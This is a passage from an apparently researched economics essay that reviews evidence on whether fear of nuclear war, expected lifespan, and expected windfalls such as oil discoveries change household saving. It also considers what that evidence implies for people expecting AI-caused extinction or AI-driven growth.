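Patric Hendershott and Joe Peek tested Slemrod's clock in *Household Saving* (1984), a study that tried to explain American household saving in general. They first corrected the official figures by counting net purchases of durable goods, such as cars, and contributions to government pension funds as saving. They also removed the part of interest income that only makes up for inflation. A saver who earns 8 percent when prices rise by 6 percent is only about 2 percent richer, but official statistics count the whole 8 percent as income.

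They then looked at year-to-year changes between 1952 and 1982, which makes it easier to separate the effects of income, wealth and age, since all three rose together over the period. A ten-minute change in the clock was associated with a change in saving of just under one percentage point, slightly less than half of Slemrod's estimate at the time. The effect was much larger when they used the official saving rate. The estimates were imprecise, at most about one and a half times their standard errors, and the two economists called them "some weak evidence" that fear of war lowers saving.

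A later chapter by Hendershott and Peek extended the data to 1985 and changed some of the corrections. The main estimates for a move from twelve minutes to two are:

| Study | Years | Saving measured | Fall in saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slemrod, yearly clock | 1948–79 | Net private, official | 1.7 points |
| Slemrod, five-year average | 1948–79 | Net private, official | 1.9 points |
| Hendershott and Peek, first study | 1952–82 | Personal, corrected | 0.7 to 0.9 points |
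| Hendershott and Peek, later chapter | 1952–85 | Personal, corrected | 1.3 points |

(Hendershott and Peek's figures are shares of expected labour income after tax, so they are not exactly comparable with Slemrod's.)

In their first study, the clock also explains little compared with other factors. On their measure, the saving rate rose by 4.1 points between 1960–61 and 1968, and less fear of war accounts for 0.7 points of that rise. The rate then fell by 7 points between 1974–75 and 1981–82. The clock accounts for 0.5 points of that fall, while the growth of household wealth relative to income accounts for 3.7, since people whose houses and shares have gone up in value have less need to save.

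Slemrod's 1982 paper predicted that the clock's move from nine minutes to midnight in 1979 to four in January 1981 would lower the private saving rate by at least 0.8 percentage points. In the figures from Hendershott and Peek's later chapter, the rate fell by roughly that much, from about 10.1 percent in 1979 to 9.3 percent in 1981. But households, whose fear of war was supposed to cause the decline, saved more in 1981 than in 1979, both in real dollars and as a share of their income. The whole decline came from companies, whose saving fell by more than 40 percent.

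### Comparing countries

If fear of war reduces saving, people in more fearful countries should save less. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, used Gallup polls that asked people to rate the chance of a world war within ten years from 0 to 10. Slemrod measured fear as the percentage of people who answered 5 or higher. In 1986, this was 49 percent in the United States, which saved little, and 15 percent in Japan, which saved a lot.

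Slemrod compared average fear of nuclear war with average net private saving in twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Without controls, saving was 2.5 percentage points lower where the share of people expecting war was ten points higher. The difference rises to 4.1 points after controlling for economic growth, the shares of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions and the share of older men still working. Leaving out the United States or controlling for military spending hardly changes the result.

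This is a strong result for only twenty countries, but it depends on how the countries are weighted. Slemrod gave larger countries more weight because an average over more people should vary less by chance. With equal weights, the coefficient shrinks from −0.41 to −0.219, with a standard error of 0.200, and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Weighting by size makes sense if saving rates differ mainly by chance, but pension systems, tax rules and habits are national, so a larger population doesn't average out their effects. With equal weights and no controls, the correlation between fear and saving is only about −0.19.

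The contrast between Japan and the United States is also weaker in the years the regression covers. From 1981 to 1984, 38 percent of Japanese people rated the chance of war at 5 or higher, which made Japan the sixth most fearful of the twenty countries. It still had one of the highest saving rates.

The estimate gives even stranger results when applied to changes over time. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that the share of Americans who thought a world war within ten years was at least 50 percent likely fell from 52 percent at the end of 1983 to 29 percent in 1989. If saving rises 4.1 points for every ten-point fall in fear, private saving should have risen by more than 9 points, roughly doubling, but no such rise occurred. Saving may respond slowly, and other things changed in those years, but these are unlikely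 to have hidden such a large effect. The estimate more likely reflects lasting differences between countries that have little to do with war.

Slemrod (1990), the published version of the paper, uses nineteen countries instead of twenty and again estimates 4.1 points. In both versions, the question may also have meant different things in different countries. Most Americans assumed that a world war would be nuclear, but Slemrod notes that people elsewhere may have understood "world war" differently, especially in translation.

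### Comparing individuals

A study of individuals avoids some of these problems, because people in the same country face the same interest rates, taxes and newspapers. The first such study seems to have been an unpublished 1985 paper by Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey. According to Slemrod, they found no consistent relation between fear of war and total saving in several advanced countries, but they did find that among Americans who answered the National Election Survey and saved anything, those who were more afraid of nuclear war saved less.

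Russett and Lackey considered the individual data more appropriate than the national data, and there are good reasons to prefer it. But their negative result for whole countries also matters. Slemrod found a strong relation when he compared countries with one another, while Russett and Lackey did not when they followed several countries over time. We would expect this if lasting differences between countries produced the pattern Slemrod found.

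Russett and Slemrod surveyed Americans by telephone in April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war was more likely were less likely to be saving, as opposed to running down their savings. Their saving had also fallen relative to other people's, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. These relations held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

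The results for changes in saving and for saving plans are more informative than the result for who was saving, because they partly compare people with themselves. Someone who has always been bad with money will have low savings in any year, but that alone doesn't explain why their saving is falling. Losing work, or expecting to, would explain the fall, and the same person might also have become gloomy about everything, including war.

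Some evidence suggests that this kind of common cause is a real problem. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies by psychologists and other social scientists. People who were anxious about nuclear war also tended to have low self-esteem, use drugs and feel that they lacked support from others. Any of these could be associated with low saving for reasons unrelated to war. Controlling for psychological characteristics helps only as far as a telephone survey can measure them.

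Low saving could also lead to fear of nuclear war, since someone who has saved little may find it comforting to think that saving would have been pointless. The same could be true of the person Musk was replying to on X, and it would be hard to tell from a survey whether the forecast or the lack of savings came first.

Fiske's review also gives reason to doubt that most people acted on their fears. In one survey, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and by the 1980s about 70 percent of Americans thought they would probably not survive one. Yet people seldom worried about it, and few even signed a petition. One group, whom researchers called hedonists, thought the prospect of war justified enjoying themselves now, as the economic theory predicts. Another group thought that war might well come and that nobody could prevent it, but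 concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime.

Fiske found that beliefs about nuclear war had changed little in four decades. If so, the clock's swings between two and twelve minutes to midnight greatly exaggerate changes in public opinion, and the estimates based on the clock are harder to explain. The later Gallup figures show that opinion could change quickly, but the fall from 52 to 29 percent came as the Cold War was ending.

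Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, addressed the most obvious weakness of the clock by compiling a new series of survey answers about nuclear war. They used it alongside the clock and found that expectations of war had significantly reduced saving in "much of the 1948-1993 era". This makes it less likely that Slemrod's original result came only from the editors' judgement. However, the studies by Slemrod, by Hendershott and Peek, and by Russett and colleagues all draw on the same decades of one country's history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments would be.

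The simplest version of the theory has not fit later data well. In 1991 the *Bulletin* moved its clock to 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest from midnight it has ever been. Slemrod's first estimate implies that the change from three minutes in the mid-1980s should have raised the saving rate by about 2.4 percentage points. Instead, American households saved a falling share of their income during the 1990s. This doesn't refute the theory, because stock prices were rising sharply, which gave households another reason to save less. But it is another case in which the effect of fear, if there was one, was smaller than the effect of wealth.

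None of these studies has anything like random variation in fear, such as an experiment that persuaded randomly chosen people that war was less likely. The best available evidence that fear of nuclear war lowered saving is therefore the surveys of individuals. They make a modest effect more likely than not, at least among people who were already frightened, but they don't allow a confident estimate of its size. The 4.1-point estimate from the comparison of countries almost certainly overstates how much saving changes when one country's fears change.

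### From nuclear war to AI

The research on fear of nuclear war applies best to people who, like Soares, expect AI to kill everyone. In Slemrod's theory, the cause of the catastrophe makes no difference as long as no heirs survive. The evidence from individuals is therefore some reason to think that people with such beliefs do save less, and that Soares's lack of contributions is not just a personal quirk.

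Most people's beliefs about AI are more mixed than their beliefs about nuclear war. They may fear that AI will cause a catastrophe or expect it to make them rich, which are both reasons to save less, but they may also fear losing their jobs to it, which is a reason to save more. Because these effects can offset each other, average saving could stay almost the same after AI becomes a common worry, even if Slemrod's theory that fear of nuclear war reduces saving is right.

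Fear of nuclear war should make companies less willing to invest, while hopes for AI have made them want to invest more. If households want to save less and companies want to invest more by the same amount, the interest rate may be the only thing that changes. National saving figures, Slemrod's main evidence, would then not show that households wanted to save less.

The two risks also differ in timing. The missiles already existed, so a nuclear war could have started on any day. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in twenty years still has to pay for the next twenty, and may want savings in case of illness or unemployment. Someone with the same overall chance of dying in a nuclear war, spread evenly over those years, would have less reason to save for the later ones. Even a perfect estimate of how saving responds to nuclear fear would therefore need adjusting for when people expect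 dangerous AI to arrive.

Fear of nuclear war was also unusually widespread. Fiske found similar beliefs among people of different ages, incomes, levels of education and political views, so any effect on saving could have shown up in national figures. If strong beliefs about AI are concentrated in a small group, that group could stop saving without visibly changing the national saving rate.

Researchers who study AI could easily repeat the problem with the Doomsday Clock by using Metaculus forecasts to measure what households expect. Like the clock, these forecasts are available for every year and come from people who follow the subject closely. They may be a reasonable guide to what professional investors think, which is how Andrews and Farboodi used them. To study households, a researcher would do better to follow Russett and Slemrod and ask the same people what they expect and what they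 save.

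## Saving when people expect a shorter or longer life

The Cold War studies measured fear of nuclear war with the Doomsday Clock or with surveys in which respondents had no money at stake. In 2011, a group of economists used money to test the beliefs of people who expected the world to end on a particular day.

### Five dollars before Judgment Day

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, predicted from the Bible that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would live through chaos until God destroyed the world in October. Camping's network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date. For *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in the two weeks before 21 May and offered people a choice between $5 immediately and a larger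 sum in four weeks.

From a range of amounts up to $500, participants circled each one they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew an amount at random. Participants who had circled that amount got a cheque for it, dated four weeks ahead, and the others got $5 at once. Nobody could gain by exaggerating, because the answers affected only whether people got the later sum, not its size.

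A follower who believed Camping's prediction had no use for a cheque dated June, because it would be worthless both in heaven and in the chaos on Earth. Many followers weren't sure which to expect. Andrews and Farboodi's formula applies to this situation, in which assets stop mattering on some date, however good or bad life is afterwards.

For comparison, the researchers made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco, who also expect Judgment Day but believe nobody can know when it will come. The median Adventist would wait four weeks for $7. Of the 23 Family Radio followers, 22 would not wait for less than $500, and the other wanted $200.

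These answers imply a minimum strength of belief. If a follower is as patient as the median Adventist and thinks ordinary life will continue with probability p, the smallest sum worth waiting for is $7/p. That sum is $14 for someone who is 50 percent sure of the prophecy and $70 for someone who is 90 percent sure. A follower who turns down everything below $500 must be at least 98.6 percent sure.

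Members of a religious group may claim more faith than they have, so a survey asking the followers how sure they were could have overstated their belief. Here the choices were private, and doubters who pretended to believe gave up money. For about half the participants, the choice had a 50 percent chance of counting. A follower in this group who secretly expected June to arrive as usual gave up about $37 on average by refusing to wait. For the rest, the chance was only 6 percent, and refusing cost about $5. Followers in the two groups gave similar answers.

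The sample is tiny, and about half of the people approached declined after reading the consent form. Ethics rules also kept the sums low, so we don't know whether an offer of $50,000 would have revealed some doubts. The larger problem is that Augenblick and colleagues measured a choice about a few dollars, not a saving rate. In their theoretical model, a full believer saves nothing. Several followers reported decisions such as spending down bank accounts or winding down businesses, but the paper doesn't measure how much they spent.

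The believers didn't return to normal immediately after the prophecy failed. On a message board, followers proposed one new date after another, usually within a day, until Camping announced on 23 May that the judgement had been spiritual. People who respond to a failed forecast by moving the date have no reason to start saving again.

People who are certain that money will soon become worthless seem to treat it that way. Their behavior is less informative about how someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within 20 years would save.

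### Longer lives in Malawi

In 2004, Malawi's government began providing free antiretroviral drugs, which slow the progress of AIDS. The drugs reached clinics near the villages in a long-running household survey shortly before its 2008 interviews. Baranov and Kohler (2018), in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, followed 1,379 adults from 2006 to 2010 and compared those who lived near one of these clinics with those who lived farther away. The two groups had similar savings before the drugs arrived.

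Afterwards, people near the clinics saved more. In 2006, only 22 percent of people had any savings. Living about 6 kilometres closer to a clinic raised the chance of having savings by 10 percentage points by 2010. It also raised the saving rate by 3 to 4 percentage points and added about six years to how long people expected to live.

The effect on savings was at least as large among people who had tested negative for HIV, so the drugs can't have worked only by making savers healthier. The drugs also gave these people less to fear from a future infection. They had at first been very pessimistic about their survival. Respondents on average put their chance of dying within five years at 39 percent, while life tables gave about 10 percent for people in their late thirties.

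Theory doesn't settle whether people who expect to live longer should save more or less. They need money for old age, but they may also expect more healthy years of work, and they have less need to save for illness and funerals. In Malawi, the need to save for old age seems to have been stronger. Baranov and Kohler estimate that each extra year of expected life raises the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points, though dividing their overall effect of 3 to 4 points by six years gives 0.5 to 0.7.

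This evidence has some limits. The survey didn't ask about savings before 2006, so Baranov and Kohler had to estimate earlier savings from earnings and possessions to check that savings weren't already rising faster near the clinics. "Savings" meant cash, bank deposits and money in savings groups. An index of other wealth, including animals, fell slightly near the clinics, so some households may simply have held more cash and fewer animals. People near the clinics also became less anxious and worked more on their farms, which could have raised their saving even if they weren't thinking about old age.

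### Learning the result of a genetic test

The Dutch study *Household Finance and Life-Cycle Economic Decisions under the Shadow of Cancer* (Kárpáti, 2022) examines bad news about life expectancy, using tests for Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of several cancers. A carrier's child has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation, so among healthy people from affected families the test result is close to random. Kárpáti estimates that carriers live about 2.7 years less than relatives who test negative.

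Over the 15 years after the test, carriers' households had on average €57,000 less in financial assets than the households of people who tested negative. This is about 15 months of a typical household's disposable income, which is a lot for a loss of 2.7 years of life. Carriers saved a smaller share of their income, but male carriers also worked less and household income was about 15 percent lower, so the wealth gap overstates the change in the saving rate.

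It also combines the effects of bad news and good news. Non-carriers had grown up expecting cancer and had just learned that their risk was ordinary. When Kárpáti compared both groups with similar untested people, most outcomes had moved in opposite directions for carriers and non-carriers.

Later research has made the carriers' prospects look better. Karpati, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Individuals With Lynch Syndrome Have Similar Survival as the General Population*, found that carriers live about as long as other people, though not as long as their relatives without the mutation. This doesn't undermine the comparison within families, but carriers who saved less because they expected to die younger than their neighbours may have been wrong, and will have less money for a retirement of normal length.

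Huntington's disease is a hereditary brain disorder that ends healthy life at about 50, and a genetic test identifies carriers with certainty. The best-known economic study of it, by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013), is about investment in education and health, not financial saving. According to Kárpáti, it found that people who test positive invest less in education and skills.

A shorter life gives people less time to benefit from education, but Huntington's can also disrupt schooling directly. In *Higher educational attainment in Huntington disease families*, Vazquez, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 14,392 adults who had a parent with the disease. If the parent fell ill at 45 or later, the odds that the child had finished upper secondary school were 2.35 times as high as if the parent had fallen ill before 25. A teenager with a sick parent may have to care for them or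 manage without their wages. Comparing carriers with non-carriers from similar families helps account for these family pressures, but the disease can also affect carriers' thinking one or two decades before it affects their movement.

In another paper, *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that fewer than 10 percent of people at risk of Huntington's disease take the test before they have symptoms. Those who don't take it make decisions about saving, work and children as if they didn't have the disease, while people who know they have it behave quite differently.

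This is hard to reconcile with the Euler equation. Someone with an affected parent starts with a 50 percent chance of having the disease. In the two-period example, a 50 percent chance of extinction cut saving from 30 to 6.7, so a 50 percent chance of losing most of one's later life should have a visible effect too. Oster and colleagues suggest that people at risk choose to be optimistic because it makes the present more bearable, even though they make somewhat worse decisions as a result. Augenblick and colleagues also treat belief as partly a choice, which people in their case make for the hope of salvation. If people who worry about AI do something similar, many who say in surveys that extinction is quite likely may keep saving as if it were impossible.

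### Mistaken beliefs about survival

Most people misjudge their chances of survival. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) surveyed people about how long they expected to live and found that young people underestimate their chances and old people overestimate them. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, a 28-year-old man has a 99.4 percent chance of living another five years but estimates it at 92.8 percent. A 68-year-old has a 71.4 percent chance of living another ten years but estimates it at 82.4 percent.

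Heimer and colleagues then put these beliefs into a standard model of saving over a lifetime. Young people in the model save 26 percent less than they would with accurate beliefs (a saving rate of 10 percent would fall to 7.4 percent), and retirees spend their savings 27 percent more slowly. The model also fits consumption data much better than one with accurate beliefs.

The 28-year-old's error is equivalent to adding a risk of death of about 1.4 percent a year. Chow and colleagues' numerical model used an annual chance of transformative AI of 2 to 4 percent, so the fears some people already have about AI could be large enough to affect saving. But the 26 percent comes from a model that assumes people act on their beliefs, and untested people in Huntington's families apparently don't.

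The survey provides some direct support, since people's errors about survival correlate with how they save after controlling for attitudes to risk and for cognitive and socioeconomic factors. Health may explain part of that correlation. *Subjective life expectancies, time preference heterogeneity, and wealth inequality* (2024), a study of American survey data, found that people in poor health underestimate how long they have left, and these people may also save little because they earn less or have medical bills.

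Heimer and colleagues attribute some of the errors to people giving too much weight to the most salient causes of death. Young people think of rare, sudden events. Extinction by AI would be another vivid cause of death, so it might influence saving more than its stated probability suggests.

### Heirs

When one person dies, their children can still inherit. This makes personal death a poor substitute for extinction in a study of saving, and the two-period household from the earlier examples, which saves 30 when nothing threatens it, shows how poor. Suppose it may die before the second period, and that it cares about its heirs' consumption as much as it would have cared about its own. If the heirs have no other income, its saving s solves

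1/(100 − s) = 0.9/(40 + s) + 0.1/s

when the chance of death is 10 percent. This is the same equation as for a 10 percent chance of displacement, because in both cases somebody the household cares about may have only the savings to live on. The household therefore saves more than it did before:

| What the household fears | Saving at 10% | Saving at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or its own death if it has no heirs | 26.3 | 6.7 |
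| Its own death, with heirs who have an income of 40 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Its own death, with heirs who have no income | 33.9 | 43.2 |

Evidence from Sweden partly fits this pattern. Fernström (2018) linked sudden declines in health to later saving and found that young, rich and healthy people ran down their savings when their chance of survival fell, but parents did not. Having a spouse apparently did not have the same effect as having children, since single people increased their savings by more than people with a spouse.

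Dying people may also pass on their wealth early. In *Giving with a warm hand*, Alessie and Angelini studied all deaths in the Netherlands from 2006 to 2013 to see whether people who knew they were dying gave money to their heirs in advance. People whose death was not sudden left less wealth than those who died suddenly, and the difference was largest, about 24 percent of financial wealth, for single people who died of cancer. Kárpáti calculated saving from changes in wealth, so gifts would look like lower saving even though they are not consumption. The carriers could have given some of their missing €57,000 to their children.

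We expect parents to cut their saving more in response to a risk of extinction, which would leave no heirs, than in response to an equal risk of their own death, but it is hard to say how much more. As Kvaerner (2016) explains, people don't know when they will die, so they hold the money they may need in old age and the money they hope to leave behind as a single sum. Economists have found it very difficult to tell how much of that sum is meant for each purpose.

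Education avoids this difficulty. Parents can leave their children a house or a bank account but not a degree, so an early death makes the degree less valuable whether or not they have children. In this respect, the Huntington's research on education may be a better guide to behaviour before extinction than research on parents' savings.

### Insurance and debt

Insurers also stay in business when an individual dies, so they can sell annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives. Suppose ten households with no heirs agree to pool their savings. Each faces a 10 percent chance of death, and one dies. The nine survivors share its savings, so each unit saved pays a surviving household 1/0.9, or about 1.11 units. This higher return exactly offsets the risk of death in the Euler equation, since 0.9 × (1/0.9) = 1. Each household saves 28.4 with the annuity and 26.3 without it. If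 the chance of death is 50 percent, each saves 20 with the annuity and 6.7 without it.

No insurer could pool extinction risk this way, because either all ten households die or none do, and if none do, there are no abandoned savings to share. The full risk therefore stays in the Euler equation, which is another reason to expect a larger cut in saving.

People who expect to die early can gain even more if the insurer doesn't know, by avoiding annuities and buying life insurance for their families. Netspar (2020), a Dutch pensions research network, reports that people in the top tenth of genetic risk have a median lifespan 4.5 years shorter than people in the bottom tenth. It warns that consumer genetic tests could raise premiums as buyers use their results to decide what to buy. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone can also avoid annuities, but has no use for life insurance, because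 nobody would be left to pay or receive the claim.

People who expect extinction could still borrow, as in Chow and colleagues' example. Someone who borrows before an early death usually leaves the debt to their estate, so their heirs inherit less, whereas extinction would leave no heirs or lenders to bear the loss. A lender who also expected extinction would want a higher interest rate, so the borrower is more likely to get a low rate from a lender who doesn't expect it. If extinction doesn't happen, the borrower will have to repay the loan from whatever savings are left.

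## Saving when people expect to be richer

Expecting to be richer would lower saving only if people start spending the money years before they have it. Oil discoveries offer a way to test whether they do, because a country knows as soon as it finds a large field that it will be richer, but doesn't sell any of the oil until much later.

### Oil discoveries

Arezki, Ramey and Sheng (2016), in *News Shocks in Open Economies*, studied 371 discoveries of giant oil and gas fields in 64 countries between 1970 and 2012, counting everything a country found in one year as a single discovery. A giant field holds at least 500 million barrels of recoverable oil, or gas with the same energy content. Production began an average of 5.4 years after discovery. The expected future revenue from the median discovery was worth 9 percent of a year's GDP at the time of the find.

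Norway is the best-known case of a country saving less because it expected to be richer. It found oil under the North Sea in the late 1960s and early 1970s and borrowed heavily to build platforms. By 1977 its current account deficit was close to 15 percent of GDP. The current account is national saving minus domestic investment, so foreign money pays for a deficit. Once Norway was exporting large amounts of oil, saving recovered and the deficit shrank.

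To see whether Norway was typical, Arezki and colleagues compared each country's saving after a discovery with its saving at other times, and allowed for events that affected the whole world in a given year. Countries drill where they hope to find oil, but they can't choose the year they find it. Past investment and current account balances didn't predict discoveries, which suggests people hadn't expected them.

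On average, saving fell as a share of GDP for about five years and then rose above its normal level. After a discovery of median size, the current account worsened by 0.21 percent of GDP at first and later improved by as much as 0.4 percent. Saving changed roughly half as much, falling by about 0.1 percent of GDP and later rising by about 0.2 percent. Chance alone would produce a fall that large about 5 percent of the time and a rise that large about 8 percent of the time. Saving also recovered sooner after discoveries on land, where production starts about two years earlier than at sea, but this difference is estimated too imprecisely to rely on.

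So the same news first lowered saving and then raised it, as the theory predicts. Suppose a country earns 100 a year and learns that oil will bring in an extra 40 in the second of the next four years. If it can borrow at no interest and wants steady consumption, it consumes 110 every year. It borrows 10 in the first year, saves 30 in the second, and draws down its savings by 10 in each of the last two years.

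The rise in the second year happens because the oil will eventually run out. A country whose income rose permanently would have no temporary windfall to put aside, and would save only enough to deal with its debts. The income from transformative AI would presumably not run out, so the oil study is useful evidence about the anticipation effect but weak evidence about the saving rate after AI arrives.

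The fall in saving is small for a windfall of this size. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a country with new wealth worth 9 percent of GDP could spend an extra 0.45 percent of GDP every year forever. If it started immediately, saving would fall by that amount, more than four times the estimate. The true gap is smaller, because the 9 percent is revenue before the cost of extracting the oil. But Arezki and colleagues also found smaller responses than their model predicted, and they suggest that uncertainty and imperfect information, which the model leaves out, might explain the difference.

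It also isn't clear that people spent much more. Total consumption barely changed for the first three years, and the estimates are imprecise. Private consumption rose somewhat after the news, but governments waited until oil production began before they spent more. The share of people in work began to fall immediately, and GDP dipped slightly, so some of the fall in national saving may have come from people working and earning less. Tests of how AI expectations affect saving should therefore cover early retirement as well as extra spending.

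Saving fell by similar amounts after oil discoveries in countries with more and less access to foreign finance. Borrowing constraints therefore seem to have mattered less than expected, since a country that couldn't borrow abroad would have to save more to pay for the wells. Arezki and colleagues suggest that countries could borrow against the oil field, but a household that expects to get rich from AI has no similar asset to offer as security.

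### Growth forecasts and borrowing from abroad

AI forecasters have in mind something closer to growth than to a single windfall. Hoffmann, Krause and Laubach (2019) found in *The Expectations-driven US Current Account* that during the 1990s and 2000s the US current account closely followed forecasts of long-run US growth relative to the rest of the world.

The forecasts came from Consensus Economics, whose surveys Chow and colleagues also used, and covered growth six to ten years ahead. *Long-run Growth Expectations and "Global Imbalances"* (2011), an earlier paper by the same economists, reports that forecasters raised their expectations for American growth relative to nine other large economies by about 1.5 percentage points between 1998 and 2003. From about 2005, they reversed roughly one point of that increase. The American deficit followed these changes with a lag, first widening and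 then narrowing.

Low interest rates abroad also made it cheap for Americans to borrow, but in the 2011 model they account for at most about a fifth of the widening and none of the partial reversal. Most of the rest comes from households consuming more because they feel wealthier, and from companies investing more.

The households in that model can't see the long-run growth rate. They infer it from productivity figures, and each quarter they treat only 2.5 percent of any surprise as a lasting change. If growth jumped permanently by one percentage point, they would have recognised only about 40 percent of the change after five years. This slow learning fits professional economists' forecasts well, but the households are extrapolating from growth that has already begun, which is rather different from saving less because of AI that doesn't exist yet.

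Obstfeld (2025) points to other causes of the trade deficit, including the federal budget deficit and China's saving rate, and notes that the United States has run a trade deficit in every quarter but one since mid-1976. Optimism about growth might explain why the trade deficit grew or shrank, but it is unlikely to explain nearly fifty years of deficits.

The result also depends on how researchers measure expectations. In *The U.S. Current Account Deficit and the Expected Share of World Output*, Engel and Rogers could explain the growing deficit very well with survey forecasts, but not with a statistical model of what people should have expected. They called growth expectations one of several possible explanations. That seems about right, because the evidence comes largely from one long rise and fall in one country. Other factors could also have raised both growth forecasts and spending,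 for example a boom in house prices.

### A growth forecast for European households

Experiments can deal with this problem by changing people's expectations at random. In September 2020, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending*, added one to a European Central Bank survey of about 10,000 households in six countries. One randomly chosen group read that professional forecasters expected the euro area to grow by 5.6 percent in 2021, which was strong growth by historical standards. Another read that the most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts were 4.8 percentage points apart, a big difference. A third group read both statements and a control group read neither. (A further group read about disagreement over its own country's growth, but this changed beliefs too little to be useful.)

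Reading the forecasts changed people's own predictions. In the control group, people whose first growth forecast was one point higher gave a second forecast about 0.76 points higher. Among people who had read the 5.6 percent figure, the difference was only about 0.1 points, so most of them had largely abandoned their earlier view. People also became less uncertain on average, even when they had just read that the experts disagreed, because many had initially been less sure than the experts.

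Since the statements changed expected growth and uncertainty by different amounts, Coibion and colleagues could estimate the effect of each on what households said they had spent one and four months later. Uncertainty here is the standard deviation of a person's own growth forecast. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors:

| Change in belief | Spending after one month | Spending after four months |
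|---|---|---|
| Expected growth one point higher | −0.8% (±0.9) | −0.5% (±0.9) |
| Uncertainty one point higher | −3.4% (±3.4) | −3.1% (±3.3) |

Greater uncertainty made households spend less. If a household spends 90 percent of its income, cutting that spending by 3.4 percent would raise its saving rate from 10 to about 13 percent. This is roughly what we would expect from precautionary saving, although the estimates are only just distinguishable from zero.

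If anything, expecting more growth made households spend less. Coibion and colleagues describe this effect as very small, about 0.1 percent of spending for a 6-percentage-point difference in expected growth, the typical spread between households. But their coefficient implies that a difference that large would reduce spending by nearly 5 percent.

If one more point of growth raises the two-period household's later income from 40 to 40.4, its spending now should rise from 70 to 70.2, or 0.3 percent. A young worker with nearly all their income still to come might spend almost 1 percent more. The estimates after one month are hard to reconcile with either increase, while those after four months are hard to reconcile only with the larger one.

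This is evidence against the growth argument, but the timing of the experiment weakens it. In the autumn of 2020, many people who expected a strong recovery may have put off spending until the pandemic was over. Households may also have thought that growth in the euro area had little to do with their own pay. Coibion and colleagues mention an experiment by Roth and Wohlfart (2020), in which people who came to think a recession was more likely planned to consume less. Lower expected growth could explain that result, but so could uncertainty alone, because a likely recession also makes the future more uncertain.

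News about AI would often change both how much growth people expect and how uncertain they are about it. If someone certain of 2 percent growth comes to see a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth, their average forecast rises by 2.8 points, and the standard deviation of their forecast goes from zero to 8.4 points. Multiplying 8.4 by the estimate in the table would be a mistake, because a small chance of a boom isn't frightening the way a pandemic is, and in the Euler equation it lowers saving. But if people respond to uncertainty about good surprises as well as bad ones, even optimistic news about AI could make them more cautious.

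### When beliefs change but spending doesn't

Coibion and colleagues had to rely on what people said they had spent, but Galashin, Kanz and Perez-Truglia (2020), in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Credit Card Spending*, used transaction records. They worked with a large Malaysian bank that phoned 2,872 of its credit card customers. Randomly chosen customers heard expert forecasts of inflation, the exchange rate or both, and the researchers then followed their card transactions for three months.

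The experiment was about prices rather than wealth, but it tests the same equation. The r in the Euler equation is a real interest rate, so saving becomes less rewarding when people expect more inflation and their bank's rate stays the same. They should then borrow more on their cards and buy things like furniture before prices go up. If they expect the currency to fall, they should buy imported goods such as electronics sooner.

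Customers revised their beliefs. For each percentage point by which the experts' inflation forecast exceeded their own, they raised theirs by about 0.24 points. The corresponding figure for the exchange rate was about 0.07. But card spending hardly changed, and the results rule out moderate or large effects. The researchers had expected these customers to be among the most likely to respond, because they were relatively well off and well educated and spent about 35 percent of their income by card.

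Galashin (2023), in *Essays on Economics of Beliefs*, considers several explanations. If customers had forgotten the forecasts, or had meant to act on them but lacked self-control, their spending plans should still have changed during the phone call, but they didn't. If customers hadn't understood what the forecasts implied, those who knew more about finance should have responded differently from the rest, but they didn't.

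Galashin's preferred explanation is that two effects cancelled out. Higher inflation is a reason to buy now, but it is also a reason to spend less, because wages don't automatically keep up with prices and people may expect to be poorer. A second experiment, which asked people what they would do in hypothetical situations, supports this explanation. The main experiment fits it less well. If customers had feared for their purchasing power, they should have become more pessimistic about their own finances, but the forecasts didn't change those expectations.

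A simpler possibility is that beliefs changed too little to affect spending noticeably. If the experts' forecast was two percentage points above a customer's own, the customer's forecast rose by about half a point. With γ = 1, that lowers the consumption growth the customer should aim for by about half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to notice in three months of card payments. Purchases of durable goods should respond more strongly, but the estimates for durables pointed, if anything, towards less spending.

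Customers' stated spending plans were only weakly related to their later spending, which matters for any research that relies on questionnaires. Galashin also cites Chetty and colleagues (2020), who found that credit card spending doesn't respond to predictable changes in income. If people don't spend more ahead of a pay rise they know is coming, they are unlikely to do so ahead of an AI boom that may never happen.

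### From a point of growth to thirty

People in a country that finds oil have some reason to expect a share of the money, because governments usually collect much of it and can pass it on through public services or lower taxes. The profits from AI would go to companies, and people who own no stock would depend on a government to tax those profits. An oil field, like an automated economy, pays little in wages (Arezki and colleagues put labour's share at 13 percent, against 64 percent in the rest of the economy), but an oil discovery doesn't put most people's jobs at risk, as AI might.

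The oil countries and the United States also borrowed from foreigners who didn't expect to get richer at the same rate. The world as a whole has no one else to borrow from, so the American evidence is most relevant if people expect AI to enrich some countries much more than others.

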